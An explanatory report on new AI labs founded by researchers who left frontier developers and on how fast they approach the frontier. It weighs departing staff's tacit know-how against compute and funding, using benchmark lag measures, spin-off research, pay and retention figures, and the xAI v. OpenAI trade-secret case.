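# New AI labs founded by departing frontier researchers, and how fast they catch up

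## What it means for a new lab to catch up, and how to time it

Since 2021, researchers and engineers have left OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other leading AI developers to found their own labs. Several of these labs have tried to match the models of their founders' former employers. Anthropic, which a group from OpenAI started in 2021, is the best known. Inflection, xAI and Mistral followed in 2022 and 2023, and more well-funded labs have appeared since 2024. Meta also rebuilt its AI effort in 2025 around people it hired from rivals. Some of these labs came close to the best public models within a year or two, others fell behind after a good start, and a few have released nothing.

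A frontier lab is a developer whose best model is among the few most capable at a given date. Leavers are researchers and engineers who worked on large models at a frontier lab and then left it. A lab staffed by leavers may near the frontier quickly because they bring tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and that others mostly learn by working with them. But famous leavers also attract money, which buys computing power, and much know-how spreads without anyone changing jobs. Weighing these explanations requires measuring how fast a lab caught up, and the result depends heavily on the measure used.

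### How a lab makes a large model

Work on a large language model starts with pretraining. The lab feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, and now images and audio too. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it as good as possible at predicting the next token, or fragment of text. Thinking Machines, the lab that OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, pretrained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*.

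Pretraining produces a model that predicts text fluently but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab makes the model useful by training it on sample answers and human judgements of its replies, then having it attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever led to good results. Much of a current model's skill at long reasoning and using software comes from this stage.

Both stages rely on experiments. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the final training run comes at the end of a long exploration in which companies run trials at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is therefore different from experiment compute, the computing power a lab uses for trials and tests. Based on media reports, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used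 most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments.

If most of a lab's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can get the same result for a fraction of the cost. This is why departing researchers might matter so much. Papers contain some of that knowledge, but they seldom describe the failed trials, which the people who ran them remember.

Better methods also raise a lab's algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab with a tenth of a rival's training compute and ten times the rival's algorithmic efficiency has the same effective compute.

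A lab can also build on existing models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher. It can still save a newcomer a lot of time. Thinking Machines generated part of Inkling's training data with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

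### When the clock starts, and what counts as arrival

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The lab's first very large computing cluster, Colossus 1, started up in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025. Grok 3 therefore took 23 months counting from the lab's founding, or six counting from the cluster's start. A lab's first large funding round is another possible starting point. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

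Each starting point suits a different question. Counting from a lab's founding includes the months it spent raising money and waiting for chips. Counting from its first cluster leaves those months out, which is fairer if the aim is to find out what the staff knew. But it also leaves out an advantage of well-known departing researchers, who get money and chips sooner than other people do. For Meta, neither date is very useful, since the company owned large clusters and had trained large models for years before its 2025 hires arrived. Founding dates are public and hard to dispute, so they are a sensible default, provided one checks whether another starting point would change the answer.

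It is harder to define when a lab has caught up. Catching up can mean reaching a fixed level, such as the capability of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or coming within a set distance of the best model of the day. In the second sense, a near-frontier model is one whose scores on broad tests are close to those of the best public model on the day of its release. How close is a matter of judgement, and informed people disagree even when the scores are level. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026 by xAI, by then part of SpaceX, scored essentially even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely used index. A portfolio manager told Axios that he still wouldn't say SpaceX and Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said the company felt behind. Part of the difficulty is that the leading labs hold back stronger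 models, so a newcomer can match the best public model and still be behind the best unreleased ones.

It also matters whether a lab stays close to the frontier. A lab that comes close once and then stops releasing strong models has shown that its people could do it with that year's methods, but not that they can keep finding new ones. The ability to keep finding new methods may be a better test of the value of know-how brought from another lab, because that know-how goes out of date.

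Some new labs are not trying to catch up. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines is betting that businesses care more about a model they can adapt than about the smartest one. A low score counts for less against a lab with that aim, but it is still some evidence of how far its team has got.

### Months to a first model, and lag

There are two main ways to time how fast a new lab catches up. The simpler is to count the months from the lab's start to its first near-frontier model. The other is to measure lag, the time since the frontier first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a developer who publishes as yaroslavvb, calculates lag as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. In that analysis, the Chinese open-weight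 model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. The best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, so a model with a short lag can still be far below the top score.

Lag can also track whether a lab stays near the frontier. If the lab releases nothing new, its lag grows by one month every month.

The two measures differ because reaching a fixed level takes less compute each year, while the frontier keeps advancing. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two years later, in March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth as much. A lab founded in March 2024 that had released a model like Gemma could truthfully have said that it passed GPT-4 within a year. But it would have been six months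 behind OpenAI, whose o1-preview had passed Gemma's score in September 2024. The best public model on the day Gemma came out, OpenAI's o1, scored 143.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's range for Gemma is 127 to 137, and the low end would mean a lag of at least eleven months. Google could also draw on its larger models, so a lab starting from scratch might not save as much compute.

The frontier has also been moving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so a lab that is a month behind now trails by more points than it would have in 2023.

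Reaching a fixed capability level quickly is weak evidence that a new lab's staff brought know-how with them, because the level gets easier to reach over time. Labs that started later could study open-weight models and distil from stronger ones. Anthropic had no such help in 2021, when no model at GPT-4's level existed. A short lag behind the best models is better evidence, especially if it lasts for several releases. Open-weight models provide a baseline for that lag. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in Epoch AI's data. Many come from Chinese labs that few people leaving American companies have joined. Leavers whose models trail by more than four months have done worse than labs that mostly had to work from public information.

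### What a benchmark score can hide

All of this rests on benchmark scores, which can mislead. Labs can train for the tests, either deliberately or by concentrating on the kinds of task the tests contain. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also raise scores unevenly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with much smaller models distilled from it. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. The small model would seem to have almost caught up if it were judged by MATH alone.

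Companies also choose which results to publish when they launch a model. When Thinking Machines previewed a smaller Inkling, it reported a score of 88.3% on the hardest part of GPQA, against 87.2% for the full-size model. Seven weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, dropped that test from its index because the leading models had saturated it, which means a score in the high eighties no longer separates a good model from the best.

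Journalists and labs most often quote the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It currently combines nine evaluations under four equally weighted headings: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, so companies can't pick their own results. Since September 2026, private test sets have made up 40% of the index's weight, double their earlier share, to make it harder to game.

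But Artificial Analysis keeps revising the index, which changes the scores. VentureBeat reported that the January 2026 revision lowered the top models' scores from 73 to 50 or below. Artificial Analysis's version history lists nine versions for 2026.

Inkling's score fell as Artificial Analysis changed its tests, although the model's weights stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reported a score of 41 at its launch on 15 July 2026. By October it scored 25 on version 4.3.2 of the index, where the top five entries scored between 54 and 58, as FutureSearch noted. In November it scored 12 on version 5.0.1, according to *Inkling*, Artificial Analysis' page on the model. Between July and October the firm removed the GPQA questions and a customer-service test for banking, on which Inkling had edged ahead of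 two Chinese rivals, and added long office projects and a harder set of programming tasks.

The changes did not lower every model's score by the same amount, so no conversion factor can make scores from different versions comparable. Comparing them directly can even make a gain look like a decline. Inkling 2 Small, a later model from the same lab, scores 31 on *Thinking Machines*, Artificial Analysis' page on the company. The original Inkling scores 12 on the same version, so the lab has gained 19 points, but the 31 would look like a drop next to the 41 from July. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of the index's results, records the date of each download for this reason.

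The remedy is to compare models only within one version of a test, and to convert the scores into months of lag before comparing across years. But Yaroslavvb applied one 2026 version to every model back to 2023 and found that the old models bunch near the floor, where their order is mostly noise. A test hard enough to rank the labs of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to who led in 2023.

### The labs

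The table lists the labs in order of founding. The first major model is the first general-purpose model a lab released for outside use, whether or not it came near the frontier. For Meta, the date refers to its new superintelligence group. In October 2026, FutureSearch found no released model from Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence.

| Lab | Founding date | Origin of the staff | First major model |
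|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | Claude (March 2023) |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | Mainly Google DeepMind | Inflection-1 (June 2023) |
| xAI | March 2023 | Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft | Grok-1 (November 2023) |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Mistral 7B (September 2023) |
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | Google DeepMind | An open-weight model (2026) |
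| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | None by October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | Inkling (July 2026) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Mainly Meta | None by October 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | Google DeepMind | None by October 2026 |

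## The view that departing staff carry the decisive know-how

On one view, some of these labs caught up so quickly because their people had built such models before and could skip many of the experiments. The saving could be large. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how AI companies could protect what they know, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A team whose methods are a year ahead of everyone else's therefore needs about a third as much training compute to match their performance.

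### Ideas, code and people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as the transformer design used in most current language models, concern training. Others improve a model after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes trained parameters, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

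According to experts RAND consulted, a researcher could give away the transformer's central mechanism in a casual conversation at a party. Other insights, such as a complete training pipeline, take tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. The same training recipe may also exist in a company's code, its internal documents and the memories of the people who developed it. Employees who leave without files have only their memories, so the case that people are the main way know-how spreads depends on how much of a recipe someone can rebuild from memory.

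In early 2025, Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and now runs it, warned of Chinese espionage and spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. That August, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, brought up the remark on his podcast, Cheeky Pint, and asked how an AI company can keep its lead when its staff can leave. Amodei replied that simple ideas, such as a small change to the transformer, soon become common knowledge or occur to someone else. As the field matures, he said, more depends on know-how and the ability to build complicated things. He said some methods are very hard to engineer and others are just a nuisance to carry out, and called these "more collective things that are more difficult to leak".

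If Amodei is right, one departing researcher takes only a little of this know-how, while a group that has worked together can take much more. His answer gives less support to the idea that a company can catch up by hiring a few stars. Several labs started with groups. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, and Mira Murati hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025).

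He also had a reason to stress how hard copying is, because he heads a company that is worth more if rivals can't copy it. He said that Anthropic shares its secrets only with the staff who need them, so many people who leave will know only part of a recipe.

### What leavers know that papers rarely include

Departing researchers' most obvious advantage is knowing which ideas failed. A lab's published training cost can leave out the work of finding this out. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute, excluding earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see whether it matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. Failed ideas explain only part of the difference, since a company also uses its chips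 to serve customers and train other models. Still, someone who had worked on V3 would know which experiments another lab could skip.

Departing staff also know which results hold up at scale. Labs test ideas on small models because they take less compute, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Scaling laws are formulas for predicting how a large model will perform from the results of smaller ones. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who both went on to co-found Anthropic, published laws that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. In 2022 DeepMind researchers corrected these laws, finding that labs should generally train smaller models on more data for a given amount of compute. A team that already knew this could have trained a stronger model with the same compute, but it lost that advantage once DeepMind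 published.

Scaling laws also help a lab plan the order of its test runs. It can train a series of models, each several times larger than the one before, and fit a curve to their errors to predict the error of the next model. If that model does worse than predicted, there is probably a fault, and the lab can look for it while a run still costs thousands of dollars instead of millions. People who have done this before know how many models to train, which changes to test together and when the evidence is good enough to start the expensive run. A paper usually gives the finished curve without the schedule or the false starts behind it.

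Large training runs also break down often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every four hours, or roughly 500 in a three-month run. Crashes are easy to notice, but a chip that keeps running and returns wrong numbers can damage a model for days before anyone sees it. Other faults come from the training method itself. The gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's parameters, can suddenly become so large that it ruins the run. The standard remedy, gradient clipping, caps the gradient's size and is easy to look up. It is harder to learn from a book how to tell whether a sudden jump in error came from the gradient, a bad batch of data or a broken chip.

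Companies regard knowledge about running large clusters as worth protecting. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of using targeted hiring to steal data-centre trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

Data work is better documented. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite C4, a large collection of web text cleaned by Google researchers, to show that filtering choices can materially affect a model's performance. They also cite Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes instructions and answers that are then used as training data. Both methods are public. A departing researcher can't lawfully take a former employer's datasets, but may remember which sources were worth the effort, which filters removed good text and at what point adding synthetic data did more harm than good.

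Judgement about what to try next is the hardest of these to pin down. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They combine a language model with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which DeepMind had used years earlier to beat the world champion at Go. Amodei told Collison that the idea was no more than that. All the leading labs had both techniques, but OpenAI built a reasoning model first, as Amodei acknowledged at the Council on Foreign Relations. Its staff had decided to pursue the combination before outsiders could see that it worked.

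Everyone could see OpenAI's first reasoning model once it was released, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A departing researcher's knowledge of one unreleased method may therefore be valuable only for months, though good judgement should stay valuable for longer.

### Spin-offs and hired engineers in other industries

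Economists and management researchers studied departing staff long before there were AI labs. The classic case is Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chipmaker. So many of its employees left to found their own chip companies that researchers call these firms the "Fairchildren". The best known is Intel, which Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded in 1968. In many innovative industries, former employees of existing firms in the industry start a fifth or more of new firms, and these tend to do better than other start-ups.

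Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied the disk drive industry from 1977 to 1997. They chose it because its technology changed very quickly and former employees of existing firms founded many of the new ones. They looked at how able the parent firms, the firms the founders had left, were to develop new technology and to enter new markets early. The more capable the parent was when the founders set up their company, the more capable the new firm was and the more likely it was to survive, as one would expect if founders carry knowledge with them.

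They also found that parents strong in both kinds of know-how produced fewer spin-offs than parents strong in only one. Their explanation is that engineers get frustrated, and see an opening, when their employer develops something promising but fails to sell it, or sees a market but lacks the technology for it. Such founders leave partly to do what their employer would not, so they may be more interested in pursuing ideas it neglected than in copying its products.

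Agarwal and colleagues describe another possible explanation for the survival result. Investors find it hard to judge a new technology, so they look at where the founders used to work. Founders who worked at a leading firm can raise money more easily, and a firm with more money is more likely to survive regardless of what its founders know. The effects of funding and know-how are even harder to separate in AI, where money buys the computing power that improves a model directly.

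Know-how might also help indirectly. Agarwal and colleagues draw on the idea of absorptive capacity, which holds that an organisation's ability to find and use new knowledge depends on what it already knows. Thousands of AI papers are published every year, and experienced researchers are better placed to tell which ones matter. If so, even a lab that relies mostly on published methods may need departing frontier researchers to use them well.

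Klepper and Sleeper's *Entry by Spinoffs* (2005) models spin-offs as exploiting knowledge from their parents, and tests the model on every firm that entered the laser industry from its beginning until 1994. Including every entrant avoids the bias of studying only well-known successes. The data supported the model's basic premise that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parents and that this knowledge shapes their initial characteristics. But inherited knowledge can shape a firm without giving it an advantage, so the study is better evidence that knowledge moves to new firms than that it determines which ones succeed.

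An existing company can also acquire knowledge by hiring. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) examined the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Using negative binomial regression, a method for count data, they found that the engineers' knowledge was more likely to reach the new employer when the firm was less tied to its own past work, when the engineers' expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineers worked outside the firm's core areas.

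A new AI lab has no past work to be tied to, which should make it easier to learn from its recruits. Song and colleagues found less transfer when recruits work on a firm's core product, as they do at a new lab, but that may matter little in a firm with no established methods for them to displace. The findings are more clearly a concern for a large company that already trains language models and hires people to do it better, as Meta did in 2025.

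Patents are limited evidence because they record what a company has written down and chosen to protect, which excludes tacit knowledge. The people who move may also differ from those who stay. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, identifies the quality of inventors' work as one factor in whether they move to another firm. If rivals mostly hire the best people, a new employer may do well because its recruits are unusually able, whether or not they learned anything useful in their old jobs.

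### Pay, notice periods and lawsuits

AI companies behave as if their staff carry something valuable. In mid-2025, some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, according to Nolan. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity worth $20 million or more to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the lab started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such offers often fail because starting a company can bring greater rewards than an employer is likely to pay.

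Nolan cites figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Amodei told Collison that losing fewer people is one of the most important ways to protect what a company knows.

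Researchers were still moving between labs in the summer of 2026, when Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to OpenAI and the Nobel prizewinner John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

Google DeepMind has tried to slow departing researchers, reportedly by holding some to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they receive their normal salary and do no work. The delay matters because their knowledge goes out of date quickly. If algorithms keep improving at RAND's rate, a researcher who sits out a year returns to a field that needs only about a third as much compute for the same result. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their rivals are based, has a strong public policy against noncompetes, so companies there have to rely more on pay and trade-secret law.

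Trade-secret law has so far given little help to labs that lose staff. xAI said that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. It sued OpenAI that September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that some American courts accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument, that a former employee in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California rejects it, so xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired or used its secrets. Its complaint described only what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI.

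xAI had earlier won a court order temporarily barring Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew his job offer. This worked against xAI because Li never started at OpenAI, so there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he allegedly took.

In June 2026 Lin dismissed the amended suit for good. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information or that its engineers knew he might have, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised her reasoning as being that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

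For now, the ruling leaves AI companies fairly free to learn from the people they hire, as long as they don't encourage new hires to bring files or reveal secrets. In a related case, Apple has sued OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, Axios reported.

The xAI case also shows why it is hard to find out what a departing employee brought with them. The theft of a customer list is easier to detect, because the competitor will start calling those customers. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a training method used in a model came from a rival, and according to Mondaq's analysis, it may be nearly impossible to trace a particular skill of a model back to a particular stolen file.

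### Whether buyers get what they pay for

High pay shows what a lab expects to get from a new hire, not what it got. Pay also depends on how much computing power the lab has. A researcher who makes the use of compute 1% more efficient saves $10 million a year at a lab that spends $1 billion a year on it, but only $1 million at a lab that spends $100 million. Pay can therefore rise because compute budgets have grown, even if researchers know no more than before.

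Hiring firms can also fail to absorb what their recruits know. In the computational model in *When Do Firms Learn by Hiring* (2026), struggling firms that hire aggressively in complex settings may learn less effectively because their recruits give conflicting advice. The model doesn't record what happened at real companies, but a lab that hires stars from several rivals at once could easily have the same problem. Recruits also need resources to apply what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, and the same must be true of a remembered one.

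The best reply is that the labs bidding for researchers are unusually well informed. They have been hiring from one another for years, and they would probably have stopped raising their offers if earlier recruits had brought little. When OpenAI offers millions to keep a researcher, it has already seen their work. DeepMind's paid notice periods are perhaps the strongest evidence, because the company gets no work from these researchers and is paying only to keep them, and what they know, away from rivals for a few months.

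Even so, a notice period keeps a person's talent from rivals as well as their secrets, and a retention bonus pays for future work as well as silence. The sums show that AI lab leaders believe their staff are very hard to replace, but not how much of this is due to know-how and how much to ability, both of which a new lab needs.

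## The view that compute and money decide who catches up

A second view is that chips and the money to buy them mostly explain which new labs have caught up. A lab with more of both can train larger models, test more ideas and outbid its rivals for staff. If so, the labs that caught up were the ones with enough money, and their founders' experience mattered mainly because it attracted investors.

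In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI concluded that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It also concluded that labs with a tenth as much compute as the leaders probably can't make up the difference by using it more efficiently.

### Why a tenfold gap is hard to close

Epoch AI's main examples are two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined, and OpenAI spent more still. Such labs can try to get more out of each chip, but this closes the gap only if their rivals don't make the same gain. If a new method triples every lab's algorithmic efficiency, a lab with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute.

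A lab short of compute would therefore have to find better methods faster than its richer rivals. Epoch AI gives some reasons it might. Scarcity forces a lab to be frugal, and a risky idea wastes less money if it fails on a small training run than on a large one. DeepSeek, for example, found a simpler form of reinforcement learning and a way to cut the memory a model needs while it runs.

Epoch AI still expects rich labs to discover at least as much as poorer labs, because they can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, also developed the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. However, Epoch AI concedes that those inventions may not have needed much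 compute, and both companies also employed many of the field's best researchers.

Copying rivals' methods and distilling their models also save compute, but Epoch AI guesses that they narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. Matching an old model is much easier than matching the newest one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If so, a lab with a tenth of a leader's compute would have more than enough to match the leader's model a year later.

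Some labs founded by departing researchers have also faced much smaller compute gaps than MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI may have had 600,000 to 700,000. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI spent about two and a half times as much. Epoch AI's argument is about tenfold gaps, and it leaves open whether a good team can overcome one of this size.

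### Experiments and the final run

The argument depends heavily on how labs use their chips. If the final training run took most of them, a newcomer that already knew the right recipe would need only enough compute for one run. But OpenAI uses most of its compute for experiments, and according to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. They do so even though they can study other companies' work, which suggests that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments.

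Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts as reported in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Only 27% of that earned money directly, by serving paying customers. The other 73%, about $6.5 billion, went to training, research, free users and other uses.

A single run can be small by comparison, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a lab gets 40% of that in practice, a million of these chips perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. They would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. No lab would use its whole fleet this way, because the chips sit in different places and many serve customers, but such a run would take less than 1% of the fleet's annual capacity.

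A lab with a tenth as many chips could do the same run in about a month if it did nothing else, but it couldn't do as many of the trials that show how to design such a run. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how people and experiments combine. Staff supply the ideas and the code for trying them out, and chips carry out the trials, so a shortage of either limits what a lab can get from the other. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

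software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If two labs have equally good staff but one has a tenth of the other's research compute, the formula implies that the poorer lab progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the richer lab's rate. To keep pace, it would need about 6.6 times as much research labour, from either more people or much better ones. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula may overstate the poorer lab's progress because it lets people substitute for chips without limit. It also describes only how fast a lab discovers methods. Founders who already know some of those methods start further ahead, though they slow down like anyone else once they have applied what they know.

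### Why know-how needs a cluster

Departing researchers also need chips to use what they remember. Many methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little or even do harm in small training runs and help more as the runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

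A researcher who took this method to a lab that could only afford the smaller run would add almost nothing there. The lab might test the idea, see a gain of 10% and drop it. A lab with a large cluster would gain a lot, because it could skip the medium-sized tests and go straight to a design the recruit had already seen work. In this case know-how and compute each make the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to ask which one produced the gain.

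Some know-how is also easy to mistake for compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it takes constant work to keep chips busy as they get faster and as labs divide training among more of them. If a company's training runs got bigger every year but kept using the same share of its chips' top speed, an outsider would attribute the whole improvement to more compute, although the engineers had to invent a good deal to stop that share from falling. People can learn this work only on a big cluster. They can take the skill to a new lab, but it is of little use until that lab has a big cluster too.

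### Money that follows reputation

Compute costs money, and well-known researchers who leave frontier labs can raise a lot of it before they have anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, and Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion within months of its founding.

Agarwal and colleagues raised the doubt that money might explain what looked like inherited knowledge among disk drive makers. The same doubt applies to AI labs. A famous researcher leaves a frontier lab, raises a billion dollars, and buys the chips to train a good model. Outsiders then credit the model to what the founder learned at the old lab. A less famous colleague who knew just as much but couldn't raise the money could not have trained it.

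It is hard to test this view by comparing famous and obscure founders with the same knowledge, or experienced and inexperienced teams with the same money. Investors rarely give billions to people with no record, and experienced researchers without money seldom produce a model that anyone notices.

Even a billion dollars is small by the leaders' standards. In late 2025 Axios put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said it could soon approach $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, Ineffable Intelligence's funding round would pay for about eight days. On the compute view, famous founders who release nothing raised enough money to start a lab but not enough to compete. Axios expected that the giants would acquire some promising start-ups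 that lacked resources.

However, reputation may be a good guide to knowledge. If investors back people from OpenAI because those people know how to build large models, the funding is a result of their knowledge rather than a separate cause. The size of a funding round can't show whether this is so, because investors would pay for a good reputation whether or not it reflected useful knowledge.

Good models also bring in money for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects that growth to help it secure a larger share of the world's compute. Comparing labs' 2026 compute with their scores would therefore exaggerate the effect of compute on those scores. A lab's compute before its first strong model is a fairer measure, though that also depends on who its founders were.

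### Evidence that algorithms have mattered more

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the compute view comes from Anthropic, one of the richest labs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute.

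A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses less than five times the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. On the same assumptions as before, it takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million to $210 million at $2 to $3 an hour. A lab with a billion dollars could afford several such runs. If the size of the final run decided who caught up, many more labs should have done so.

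Kaplan's data also show that capability sometimes rose while pretraining hardly improved. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reproduces the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 against GPT-4.5's 137, although its loss was higher, at 0.902 against 0.876. Better pretraining can't explain these differences, so most of the gain probably came from post-training.

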